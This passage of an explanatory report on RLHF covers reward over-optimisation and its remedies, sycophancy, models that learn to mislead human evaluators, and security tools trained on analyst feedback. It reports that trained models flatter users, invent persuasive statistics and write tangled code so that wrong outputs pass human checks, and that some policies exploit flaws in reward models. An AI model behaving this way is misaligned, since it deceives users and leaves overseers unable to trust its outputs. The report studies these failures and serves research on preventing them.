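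Kwa and colleagues also prove that if errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and quality has no upper limit, then loosening the KL penalty raises true quality without limit. This result depends heavily on independence, which they accept probably doesn't hold in practice. In the three-response example, the only error is 1.8 points on C. That is nothing like a heavy tail, but it falls on a mediocre response that the policy can easily write more often, and errors like this are enough to cause ordinary over-optimisation.

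They looked for heavy tails in two open reward models and mostly found light ones. Scores for 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model roughly followed a bell curve, though scores for random token strings were more ambiguous. They also searched for token strings that one of the reward models would score extremely high. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, but the chat model was extremely unlikely to write it. A policy that wrote it 1% of the time would raise its average reward by about 0.02 and have a KL divergence of about 13 from the chat model.

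So this failure probably doesn't explain what goes wrong in RLHF today. The proof also shows only that such policies exist, and training might never produce them. Still, a future reward could have heavier tails, and capping the reward is an easy way to rule the problem out.

### What helps, and by how much

Early stopping is the simplest remedy. Developers save copies of the policy during training, measure their quality with something other than the reward model, and keep the best one. In the three-response example, this would keep quality at 0.40, whereas further training would cut it to 0.22. For the loosely constrained DPO runs, it would mean stopping after about a quarter of the data. A small sample can be enough to measure quality. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) deals with a related problem, in which several models jointly steer the responses without further training, and uses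 a small set of gold-scored samples to set each model's weight. Early stopping doesn't correct the reward model's errors, so it can only find the best policy that training happens to reach.

To reduce those errors, developers can train several reward models, called an ensemble, and average their scores, so that a bad response scores well only if most of them overrate it. The benefit depends on how different their mistakes are. If five models make equally large but unrelated errors, averaging cuts the variance of the error by 80%. If the correlation between any two models' errors is 0.5, averaging cuts the variance by only 40%, and adding more models with the same correlation could never cut it by more than half. Reward models trained on the same comparisons, or built from the same language model, are likely to share many mistakes.

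*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) supports combining reward models, using a gold model in place of human judgement. But in *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026), policies learned to supply whatever each reward model scored too highly, inventing specific details under one and deflecting questions under another. Combining reward models from different families left quality, as rated by a judge model, lower than training with no correction, and so did a penalty on length. The DPO experiments had also found that correcting for length changed the trade-off but did not stop over-optimisation.

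The same study had more success with audits, which use a limited number of gold-reward checks during training and penalize the policy for any problems they find. For example, developers could set an average penalty of 0.1 per response by checking one response in ten and deducting 1 point, or by checking one in a hundred and deducting 10. When the average penalty was the same, frequent audits with small penalties raised quality, while rare audits with large penalties barely changed it. Audits require a gold reward good enough to catch the problem, and most developers don't have one.

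Pessimistic methods account for possible errors in the reward model. The standard version considers every reward function within some distance of the learned one and picks the policy whose worst-case reward is highest. This can be too cautious. If the rewards in the three-response example could be wrong by up to 4 points in total, the standard method would make A, B and C equally likely, discarding everything the reward model had learned about which responses are better.

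Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, instead minimise regret, which is how much worse the chosen policy does than the best policy for the true rewards. With the same 4-point allowance, their method would give A, B and C probabilities of 8%, 33% and 58%. This keeps the reward model's ranking but hedges in case the model is wrong. With the true qualities assumed above, it scores 0.45, compared with 0.40 for the standard method. In practice, the method adds a small bonus to the rewards used by GRPO.

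In the experiments, the highest gold reward on held-out prompts was 1.43, compared with 1.27 for ordinary GRPO and 1.20 for PPO. The standard worst-case method reached only 0.79, so pessimism can reduce the gold reward more than the over-optimization it is meant to prevent. Developers also have to estimate how wrong the reward model might be. If their estimate is too low, the method comes close to relying on the reward model as it is, and if it is too high, the method comes close to choosing at random.

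The remaining remedy is to keep retraining the reward model on fresh preference comparisons of the policy's latest responses, as Anthropic did. Gao and colleagues used their reinforcement learning formula to predict the benefit. If a policy covers the same total distance d in k rounds instead of one, with a new reward model for each, its final gold reward rises by b × d × log k. Going from one round to two adds 0.69 × b × d, and doubling again to four adds the same amount. The prediction assumes that every new reward model is as good as the first, and the formula must fail if the rounds become very short.

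*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) tested repeated rounds of RLHF with a gold model supplying the labels. Over-optimisation shrank from round to round, but the improvement levelled off after about three. Restarting each round from the original policy, instead of continuing from the last one, was the most robust choice, though it gave up some room for improvement. Repeated rounds still seem the best-supported remedy for a developer who can afford more labels, because they add information instead of only limiting the use of a faulty score. In practice, however, human judges would have to supply those labels, and more rounds would not correct a mistake that the judges make consistently.

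### Spotting over-optimisation without a gold reward

Outside experiments, developers have no gold curve to watch, and the numbers that training produces automatically are poor substitutes. The proxy reward rises whether or not quality does. In the DPO experiments, neither the training loss nor the policy's accuracy at ranking pairs of responses showed which copies of a given model wrote better summaries.

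The entropy bonus is a more informative signal. In Çağatan and Akgün's experiments, it shrank during stable runs and grew during runs that over-optimised, so a policy whose output becomes steadily more random deserves a closer look. This is only a correlation, and its sign might differ in another setup. Lanchantin's mathematics runs, for example, became less random as they improved.

*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that accidentally learned to give high scores to apologies, a pattern that anyone reading a few dozen outputs would probably notice. The paper also compared the policy's internal activations on eight over-optimised responses and eight normal ones and found clear differences between the groups, but sixteen responses are too few to establish a reliable detector. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues,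 2026) lists excessive length and deferential formatting among the features that policies tend to exaggerate, because they are easier to produce than better reasoning.

The most dependable check is to have people compare responses from successive copies of the policy, using prompts and judgements that played no part in training. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, recommends this along with adversarial prompts and safety tests. If a newer copy wins only 45% of the time against an older one, about 400 comparisons are enough to put that result two standard errors below 50%. A few hundred judgements at each of several checkpoints is a small fraction of the number needed to train a reward model.

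These judgements are only as reliable as the people making them. Gao and colleagues cite an early OpenAI experiment in which a simulated robot hand, trained on human feedback, learned to look as if it was grasping a ball. The people judging it approved, so more of their judgements would only have confirmed the mistake.

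## Why do models trained on approval flatter and mislead people?

A perfect reward model would end over-optimisation, because its score would always match human judgement, but it would not correct mistakes in that judgement. The simulated robot hand would still have learned to fake its grasp, because people rewarded the fake. When people reward the wrong thing, a more accurate reward model only reproduces their mistake more exactly. In language models, this mostly shows up as agreement with the user's errors and as wrong answers that look right.

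Sycophancy means telling people what they want to hear instead of what is accurate, and its most familiar form is agreeing with users to please them. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found sycophancy in all five assistants they tested, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The assistants praised a poem or an argument more when the user claimed to like it. When a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. The assistants often accepted a user's error even though they could give the correct answer. One could name John Donne as the author of his poem "Song", but went along with a user who credited it to Sylvia Plath.

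### How a small preference for agreement grows

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training makes this worse. They start from the best possible policy, which multiplies each response's reference probability by exp(reward / β) and rescales. Take a prompt that contains a false belief, and suppose every response either agrees with it or corrects it. Let p be the share of the reference model's responses that agree. Let m₁ be the average of exp(reward / β) over the agreeing responses, and m₀ the average over the corrections. After training, the share that agrees is

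p × m₁ / [p × m₁ + (1 − p) × m₀]

Subtracting p gives the change:

change = p × (1 − p) × (m₁ − m₀) / [p × m₁ + (1 − p) × m₀]

Everything here except m₁ − m₀ is positive, so training increases agreement exactly when m₁ is larger than m₀. If agreement comes in degrees, training increases it exactly when it has a positive covariance with exp(reward / β), meaning that the two tend to be high together.

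Suppose a model agrees with the user 30% of the time and corrects them otherwise, and every agreeing response scores 0.5 higher than every correction. Under the Bradley–Terry model, that gap means raters would pick the agreeing response 62% of the time. Training with a KL penalty weight of β = 1 raises the model's rate of agreement to 41%, while β = 0.1 raises it to 98%.

Strong training can make even a model confident in its own knowledge agree much more often. With β = 0.1 and the same gap in score, a model that started out agreeing in 1 of 1,000 responses would end up agreeing in 13% of them. Shapira and colleagues say that a confident model is largely unaffected, because p × (1 − p) is then close to zero, but that is true only when training is gentle.

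Real scores vary within each group, which changes how the strength of training affects the outcome. When β is large, exp(reward / β) is roughly 1 + reward / β, so the group with the higher average reward becomes more common. When β is small, the few highest-scoring responses dominate. Suppose agreeing responses always score 1, while one correction in ten scores 2 and the other corrections score 0. A model that starts by agreeing half the time would agree 62% of the time with β = 1, but only 15% with β = 0.25. Lowering β can instead increase flattery if a few flattering responses score extremely well.

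The gap in reward comes from the comparisons in which one response agrees and the other corrects. If Bradley–Terry describes the raters exactly and there is unlimited data, the gap in average reward equals the average log-odds with which raters choose agreement. Agreement can therefore win most comparisons and still earn a lower average reward. For example, if nine tenths of the agreeing responses beat corrections 60% of the time and the rest beat them only 1% of the time, agreement wins 54% of comparisons, but its average reward is lower because the log-odds for the 1% cases are so negative. When Bradley–Terry doesn't fit, the paper's guarantee of a gap holds only if the raters' bias is large compared with the error in the fit.

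To test how often reward models favour agreement, the researchers added a user's suggestion or challenge to factual questions. They had a language model write 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected them, then scored the responses with three open reward models of about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. This figure is rough, and the instructions to agree may also have produced a more encouraging tone, which reward models may favour in itself. One prompt asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue, and agreeing with that is not really a failure.

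They then let a reward model pick the best of N responses from a different language model. Sycophancy rose with N on prompts where the reward model had scored agreement higher, and fell on the others. This supports the theory, but the same reward model had measured the gap and chosen the responses, so the result was to be expected. A PPO-trained version of the second language model was also more sycophantic than its SFT version.

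The proposed correction subtracts a penalty from the reward of any response that agrees with a false belief. The penalty is β × log (m₁ / m₀), or zero if m₁ is smaller than m₀, and it brings agreement back to its starting rate. In the first example above, the penalty is 0.5, which equals the gap in score. The resulting policy has the smallest KL divergence from the ordinary RLHF policy of any policy that agrees with false beliefs no more often than the reference model does, so the correction changes the rest of training as little as possible.

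Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with this penalty, but they cite Papadatos and Freedman (2024), who reduced sycophancy in best-of-N sampling by subtracting a similar signal. Identifying users' false beliefs and the responses that endorse them is harder than applying the penalty. A developer who could do so reliably would have solved much of the problem, while an unreliable detector adds another score that the policy can learn to exploit. The penalty also does not remove sycophancy the model had before reinforcement learning.

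### Do raters really prefer agreement?

The theory depends on raters being biased, and Sharma and colleagues had looked for such a bias in Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of responses on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and assertiveness, then fitted a model to predict the raters' choices from those features. The model was right 71.3% of the time on new pairs, about as accurate as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features. But no single feature changed a response's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points, and truthfulness also raised that chance.

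A harsher test used 266 common misconceptions. The reward model behind Claude 2 scored a persuasive sycophantic answer above a bare correction 95% of the time. Corrections that explained the mistake usually did better, but on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer still scored higher 45% of the time. Each sycophantic answer was the best of 4,096 attempts according to an earlier reward model, so ordinary answers would be less convincing. Crowdworkers without internet access usually preferred the truthful explanation, though less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They were judging answers to someone else's misconception, so their errors seem to come more from being misled than from enjoying flattery.

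Best-of-N sampling with the Claude 2 reward model reduced two kinds of sycophancy, while reinforcement learning against it increased two kinds. The model was already sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, so preference data can be only part of the explanation.

Researchers at Meta have since raised a more basic problem, which is that agreeing with a user is often correct. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used a language model to rate how far each response agreed with the user and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. The model's ratings matched the majority of three human labellers on 92% of 299 examples. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often the more agreeable response won than the less agreeable one.

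| Preference data | All comparisons | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic's crowdworkers) | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena (users of a public website) | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment (annotators in five countries) | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

In all three datasets, the two responses were most often equally agreeable. Bhattacharjee and colleagues rightly conclude that the data weaken the simple story in which raters like agreement and so teach models to flatter. The −2.3 suggests that the choice of raters and task can remove the bias. But training can amplify a small preference in the data. When two HH-RLHF responses differed in agreeableness, the more agreeable one won 59% of the time, which is odds of 1.43 to 1. If that were purely a reward for agreement, training with β = 0.1 would multiply the odds of agreeing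 by 1.43¹⁰, or about 35. This overstates the danger, because much of that agreement was deserved and agreeable answers may win for other reasons. The study didn't train any models on the three datasets, so it doesn't show how much of the bias survives training.

Shapira and colleagues suspect that the bias is worst when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answer, because that person is likely to share the prompt's misconceptions. They haven't tested this. When a chat product collects thumbs-up ratings, every rater is judging an answer to their own prompt.

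### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI trains its models on several weighted reward signals at once. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". The account gives no weights, but a hypothetical example shows how this could happen. If the primary signal scores an honest answer 1 point above a flattering one, and the click signal scores the flattering one 3 points higher, the combined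 reward favours the honest answer only when the click signal has less than a quarter of the total weight.

OpenAI had three chances to catch the problem before launch. The model generally did well on offline tests, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts, but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve launches measured sycophancy. A small number of users then tried the model and seemed to like it. Such trials rely on clicks, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, so this one largely measured approval again. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, although nobody explicitly reported sycophancy and some were more worried about tone and style. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reaction and launched the model, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

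The problem was clear by Sunday 27 April. That night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's account is unusually good evidence that approval can mislead developers as well as models, but weaker evidence about the effect of the thumbs-up signal. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, several things had changed at once, and it reported no experiment that removed only that signal.

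OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process and treat bad behaviour as a reason to block a release. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 newer models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude 4.6 Opus, 3,298 prompts designed to draw out undeserved agreement. Their rates of sycophancy ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%. On average, the models were sycophantic 34.2% of the time when the user seemed closed to disagreement and 14.0% when the user seemed open to it. The results show that a capable model can mostly avoid sycophancy, but the prompts are artificial, so the figures don't measure how often people encounter it in ordinary use.

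Some sycophancy arises after training. Putting a one-paragraph profile of the user before the prompt raised undeserved agreement in all 14 models, by 7 points on average. The increase was 21.4 points for GPT-4o Mini and 0.3 for Claude 4.6 Opus. A profile of somebody else made little difference. A developer could therefore fix the reward and still bring back some sycophancy by adding a memory feature that stores information about the user.

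### Wrong answers that look right

A rater with no stake in the answer can still approve a bad one because it is convincing. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured whether training makes this more common, using two tasks with known answers.

In the first, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. The researchers trained it with PPO, using a reward model that had learned either from people's verdicts on such arguments or from general preferences on Chatbot Arena. They then hired 35 people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, gave them three minutes to decide which answer was right, and paid them twice as much if they were correct.

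In the second task, a 7-billion-parameter coding model wrote programs, and ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether each one worked. Their verdicts were too few to train a reward model, so the researchers rewarded the coding model when its program passed the two simplest tests for the problem. They chose this rule because the students tended to check programs with a few simple tests. This reward imitates hurried human judgement, but training on it isn't RLHF in the strict sense.

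Evaluators judged 250 questions per task without knowing whether an output came from before or after training.

| Task and training reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
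| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' actual accuracy barely changed. With two possible answers, random guessing would be wrong 50% of the time, and people shown the first trained model's arguments were wrong more often than that.

The trained question-answering model invented more believable evidence, including statistics, and stopped contradicting itself halfway through an argument. The trained coding model wrote tangled programs with fewer helper functions, which made people rely on their own quick tests. Its wrong programs often passed all of those tests. One such program passed 26.8% of the full set of tests, while the untrained model's attempt passed 58.3% and contained a mistake that was easy to spot.

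The evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests, so carelessness doesn't explain the result. When the researchers rewarded correct answers instead, accuracy improved and the models misled people far less, which suggests that the flawed reward was the cause. The programming result is less certain because it comes from only ten evaluators and has a p-value of 0.049.

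Examining the model's internal activations didn't help much either. Earlier researchers had used activations to identify flawed programs from a deliberately sabotaged model almost perfectly, but a similar method did little better than chance on the trained coding model.

These models are small by 2026 standards, so we can't assume that current assistants have the same error rates. A stronger model might answer more of the questions correctly and so mislead people less often, but its wrong answers might also be more convincing. We can't tell from the experiment which effect would be larger.

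### Longer answers

Models can also win approval in a cruder way, by writing longer answers. Length explained part of the gain from feedback training in OpenAI's 2020 summarisation work. Wen and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Singhal and co-authors in which a model trained on upvotes from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, learned to write long, lower-quality responses. They also cite research on programming questions as evidence that people approve of flawed answers when the answers are wordy.

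In 2025, online training runs by Lanchantin and colleagues still showed a bias towards long answers. A long answer may contain more of what the user needs. But length is easy to measure, unlike truth, so developers can correct for it when they compare models. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* found that penalising length during training is less reliable.

### Can people reward what they cannot judge?

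*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) argues that, in general, people can't reward qualities they can't judge. If raters can't tell a correct proof from a plausible but wrong one, nothing in their comparisons favours the correct one. More such comparisons would only show in greater detail what raters find plausible.

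The experiments above support a narrower version of this objection. In the question-answering task, the correct answers came from three to five people who had read the passages with no time limit. So people could judge those questions well, but not in three minutes with a persuasive argument in front of them. Much of the apparent limit on human judgement may come from how much checking developers pay for. The objection is much harder to answer for work that no expert could check in a reasonable time, and neither experiment tested such work.

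One way to help raters is to have a second model critique the response, since checking the flaws it points out is easier than finding them unaided. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024) applies this to code. Wen and colleagues credit Saunders and co-authors (2022) with testing critiques on subtle, misleading errors, but say that most research on assisting raters hasn't. Such tests matter here because a critic that catches ordinary bugs may miss the mistakes that survive training against human approval. A critic can also be wrong, and a rater who can't judge the answer may not be able to judge the criticism.

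Another approach is to measure satisfaction later, once users have found out whether the advice worked. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first note on the incident, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. The note reported no results. Delayed ratings should help when advice fails visibly, as with a bad recipe or a command that crashes a server. They would do little for users who never discover the mistake, and it may be hard to tell which of many answers a delayed rating reflects.

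Developers can also write down how the model should behave and reward it for complying, and there is some evidence that this works. Sharma and colleagues added a request for truthful answers to the start of the conversation that the Claude 2 reward model was scoring, and its choices became less sycophantic without any new human data. The reward model could evidently recognise truthful answers better than its usual scores showed. But a judge can only choose from what the model writes. On the hardest misconceptions, when a model instructed to be sycophantic made 4,096 attempts, even a perfect judge ended up with a sycophantic answer about 25% of the time, compared with about 75% for the ordinary reward model.

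Written guidelines don't change a model's behavior unless training and testing enforce them. OpenAI's Model Spec, its published description of how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy when OpenAI released the April update. OpenAI concluded that it also needed strong tests of whether its models met its stated goals.

The wording of a grading rubric can also encourage sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write rubrics for 20 attractive values, such as empathy and supportiveness, without mentioning sycophancy. The rubric for supportiveness penalised responses that "challenge the user's position", and the one for social harmony favoured avoiding corrections even when the user had the facts wrong. For each value, they trained one copy of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with a judge that followed the rubric, and another with a judge that followed its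 opposite. After 1,000 steps of GRPO, undeserved agreement averaged 39.9% in the models trained with the rubrics and 36.9% in those trained with the opposites, and it was higher with the rubric for all 20 values.

The difference is small, and the researchers had picked values likely to produce it. Twenty values chosen at random had effects in both directions. Still, the difference arose even though a model, rather than people, judged the answers. The model followed written criteria that implicitly defined kindness as agreement.

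## Which security tools learn from human feedback, and how?

Most security products give analysts some way to correct them, and trade writers have sometimes called any such feedback RLHF. In March 2023, an article on the news site Help Net Security recommended "the use of RLHF (or human insights)" against phishing, and one of its examples was employees reporting suspicious emails to their security team. Each report labels a single email, so collecting these reports isn't in itself RLHF.

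None of the developers discussed below has described a security tool trained with RLHF in the strict sense. *What Is RLHF?*, by the security company Palo Alto Networks, uses the term in that sense, but its examples are ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini rather than security products.

Some developers train the language model on preferences with direct preference optimization (DPO). *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* (Weerawardhena, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) describes how Cisco did this for Foundation-Sec-8B-Instruct, a chat model for security work. *RedSage* (Suryanto, Naseer and colleagues, 2026) describes an open model of the same size trained this way, and ZySec AI's *ZySec-7B* is a third example. CrowdStrike (2025) trained its triage assistant, Charlotte AI, on analysts' decisions but did not name the method. Microsoft stores analysts' corrections as text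 that its triage agent uses later.

| Tool | Signal | Training method | Published evidence | Undisclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation-Sec-8B-Instruct | Synthetic data, with the preference data revised after human testing | SFT, then DPO | Scores on 13 benchmarks | Who the testers were and how much their judgements changed |
| RedSage | General-purpose comparisons from the Tülu 3 project | SFT, then DPO | Scores with and without DPO | Little, since the data, model and code are public |
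| ZySec-7B | A dataset covering over 30 security topics | DPO | No benchmark results on its model card | Who or what chose the preferred answers |
| Charlotte AI | Analysts' decisions, explanations and scores | Not named | Over 98% agreement with CrowdStrike's own analysts | The algorithm, the mix of alerts and the share of attacks missed |
| Microsoft's Security Alert Triage Agent | Analysts' written corrections to email verdicts | None described; the agent stores lessons in its memory | A mention of controlled evaluations, without figures | How much the lessons improve accuracy |

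### Cisco's security chat model

Cisco made Foundation-Sec-8B by continuing to pretrain Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on about 5 billion tokens of security text. This gave the model a good deal of security knowledge, but it could not reliably follow instructions. In August 2025, Cisco released Foundation-Sec-8B-Instruct, a version trained with SFT and then DPO.

For this training, the team relied on synthetic examples, which it generated, graded for difficulty and checked automatically, discarding those that fell short. The model then went through "several rounds of human preference testing", and the team used the results to improve the preference data. Cisco's model is therefore the closest of the five to RLHF, because people compared answers and their preferences affected later training. But Weerawardhena and colleagues don't report how many people took part, whether they were security specialists,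 or how many training examples changed as a result.

The researchers avoided using this stage to teach the model new facts about security, because earlier work suggested that doing so makes a model more likely to make things up. They also found that large amounts of security data made their knowledge tests less informative. The model's security knowledge therefore had to come mainly from pretraining.

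They compared the result with Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct, Meta's chat version of the same starting model. Suryanto and colleagues later tested both models. The table gives both sets of results as percentages.

| Benchmark | Cisco's model, tested by Cisco | Llama, tested by Cisco | Cisco's model, tested by Suryanto and colleagues | Llama, tested by Suryanto and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 (chat) | 35.5 | 24.5 | not run | not run |
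| CTIBench-RCM (matching flaws to weakness types) | 69.2 | 55.8 | 69.4 | 58.3 |
| CTIBench multiple choice | 64.4 | 61.7 | 63.2 | 58.2 |
| CyberMetric | 83.0 | 84.7 | 83.0 | 82.8 |
| SecBench | 68.5 | 72.3 | 68.8 | 59.7 |
| SecEval | 83.3 | 85.5 | 65.5 | 35.4 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 60.2 | 67.9 | 64.1 | 67.3 |
| IFEval (following precise instructions) | 81.1 | 79.1 | 76.2 | 77.8 |

CTIBench-RCM tests whether a model can identify the CWE behind a CVE from the CVE's description. In Cisco's tests, its model beat Llama by 13.4 points on this benchmark, and also beat two stronger general-purpose models, GPT-4o mini (65.5%) and Llama 3.1-70B-Instruct (62.3%). But it lost to the smaller Llama on four of the six security benchmarks Cisco ran: CyberMetric, SecBench, SecEval and a CTIBench test of rating a flaw's severity, where it scored 80.2 to Llama's 81.5. The report's claim that the model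 is better at "a range of cybersecurity tasks" rests on two tests from the same family.

Some of these losses may not be real. CyberMetric has 500 questions, so the 1.7-point difference is only eight or nine questions, and a different choice of questions could easily produce a gap that size. On SecBench and SecEval, the two research groups disagree about which model is better. Suryanto and colleagues used only SecBench's English questions, which may explain part of the disagreement. On SecEval, Llama scored 35.4%, well below the 54.3% its pretrained version scored when given five worked examples first, so Llama probably lost many points by answering in the wrong format.

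The gain on CTIBench-RCM and the loss on MMLU appear in both sets of tests. Neither can be attributed to preference training without more evidence, because the two chat models also differ in their pretraining and SFT. Most of the CTIBench-RCM lead seems to come from pretraining. When Suryanto and colleagues tested the two models before any chat training, Cisco's already scored 75.4% and Meta's 65.8%.

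The AlpacaEval gain is more plausibly an effect of DPO, since that benchmark measures which answers a judge prefers. But the judge is a language model, and the questions are general. Cisco's testers must have judged whether the model gives security staff better answers to security questions, but Weerawardhena and colleagues published no figures from those tests.

### The same model with and without DPO

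*RedSage* offers a cleaner comparison because Suryanto and colleagues tested their model both before and after DPO. The difference between the two scores shows what DPO changed. They started from Qwen3-8B-Base, a pretrained model from Alibaba, and continued its pretraining on nearly 12 billion tokens, mostly security text. They then fine-tuned it on 266,000 synthetic security conversations plus general examples, and applied DPO last.

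DPO made the model better at following instructions, raising its IFEval score from 80.0% to 83.4%. It also improved the model's written answers to 240 open-ended security questions, though another language model graded them. Without DPO, the model was correct about as often as Qwen3-8B, the ordinary chat model. With DPO, it was correct about 7 percentage points more often than Qwen3-8B, or on roughly 17 more questions.

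On CTIBench-RCM, however, accuracy fell from 76.7% to 70.6%. Accuracy on the researchers' own 30,000 multiple-choice questions fell from 85.7% to 84.8%, a small drop but too large to attribute to chance on a test of that size. The average over nine security tests from other groups barely changed, from 81.3% to 81.1%. Part of the CTIBench-RCM drop may come from a change in answer format, because a program looks for the answer in a fixed pattern and a model tuned to write helpful prose may not follow it.

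These results fit Lambert's view that preference training mostly changes style. The comparisons used for DPO came from Tülu 3's general collection, so the security model learned which answers people or models prefer when the requests are ordinary ones. An obvious next experiment is to use comparisons made by security specialists, which might preserve the model's accuracy on CVEs or might make no difference.

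ZySec-7B has less evidence behind it. ZySec AI built it on Zephyr, a chat model from Hugging Face, and says it used DPO. The company lists over 30 areas of training, from cloud security to payment-card standards, "each enriched with thousands of data points". The model card doesn't give the source of the preferred and rejected answers or any test results, so we can't tell whether the tuning helped.

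Other preference-tuned models do narrower tasks and don't use human raters. *Teaching an Old LLM Secure Coding* (2025) trains a model to prefer a secure version of a program over an insecure one. The model first learns to name the relevant CWE and explain the problem before it writes the code. Preference training then focuses on the parts that make one version safer, because the two programs may be mostly identical. *From SFT to RL* (2026) trains a model to find vulnerabilities in existing code. The fine-tuned model writes eight analyses of each program, and an automated judging procedure sorts them into preferred and rejected analyses for DPO.

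Replacing the human rater makes sense for code, because whether a program contains a known flaw doesn't depend on taste. It is harder for a question such as how to explain a breach to a company's directors, where a good answer depends on what they need.

### Why is there so little security preference data?

When Cisco released its model, Weerawardhena and colleagues knew of no high-quality dataset or benchmark for checking whether a model's security answers match human preferences. They contrast this with medicine and law, where other researchers have stressed the need to test models against field-specific judgements. They also searched eight open collections of general training data and estimated that security made up 0.2% to 1.8% of the prompts. Existing security benchmarks concentrate on application security and cover little of the work of a SOC.

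Security-specific preference data may still have been scarce in 2026. Suryanto and colleagues used general preference data even though they had put great effort into collecting security text. *Cybersecurity AI (CAI) Dataset* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2026) surveys security models and lists about half a dozen tuned on instructions or preferences. Of these, it describes only ZySec-7B as trained with DPO.

Cost is part of the explanation, but probably not all of it. InstructGPT's reward model learned from rankings on about 33,000 prompts. Comparing one pair of answers for each of that many prompts, at five minutes per pair, would take a security analyst 2,750 hours, or about a year and a half of full-time work, which a large security company could pay for.

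Publishing the result would be harder, because realistic security questions contain secrets. Mayoral-Vilches collected 26 million prompts from people using CAI, an open-source tool that lets language models carry out security tasks. He reports that users routinely pasted working passwords and the names of live servers, even though they knew the tool recorded what they typed. His company, Alias Robotics, releases the data only to partners and selected customers.

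Even full access to these logs would not solve the problem for defenders. By his rough automatic count, only 4.4% of the prompts concern defence, while 36.4% concern offensive work. The logs also record what people asked and what happened next, but don't include a second answer for someone to compare with the first.

### Charlotte AI

Companies whose business is handling alerts probably hold the largest collections of expert security judgements. At CrowdStrike, for example, analysts in the Falcon Complete service investigate alerts for customers. In February 2025 the company launched a triage feature for Charlotte AI, trained on "millions of real-world triage decisions" from that work. For each new alert from a laptop, server or other device, Charlotte AI assigns a priority, classifies it as a true or false positive, and recommends what to do.

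CrowdStrike has since said that its analysts record which signals mattered in a case, how they interpreted the intruder's intent and why they acted as they did. They also review and score Charlotte AI's decisions during real intrusions. The company calls these records and scores "reinforcement data".

That phrase could describe several methods. CrowdStrike could fit a reward model to the scores and run reinforcement learning against it, which would be close to strict RLHF, except that strict RLHF uses comparisons instead of scores. It could fine-tune the model on the analysts' explanations and on the model's own highest-scoring decisions, which is supervised learning. It could also use the scores only to detect drops in accuracy. CrowdStrike doesn't name an algorithm in either of its two accounts, so we can't tell which method it uses for Charlotte AI.

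At launch, CrowdStrike said that Charlotte AI saved customers over 40 hours of work a week on average. It calculated this by multiplying the number of alerts Charlotte AI handled by five minutes, Falcon Complete's estimate of how long a person spends on each. Forty hours therefore corresponds to 480 alerts a week. The calculation assumes that nobody spends time checking Charlotte AI's verdicts.

CrowdStrike also advertises "98% triage accuracy", which a footnote defines as the share of Charlotte AI's decisions that match those of Falcon Complete's analysts. This is a reasonable test of whether the tool has learned to imitate the analysts. But it isn't an independent measure of how many attacks the tool catches, because the same team supplied both the training decisions and the ones that count as correct. CrowdStrike cites a perfect detection score in a 2025 evaluation by MITRE, an American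 non-profit organisation, but as evidence for its Falcon platform, not for the accuracy of Charlotte AI's triage.

### What 98% accuracy can hide

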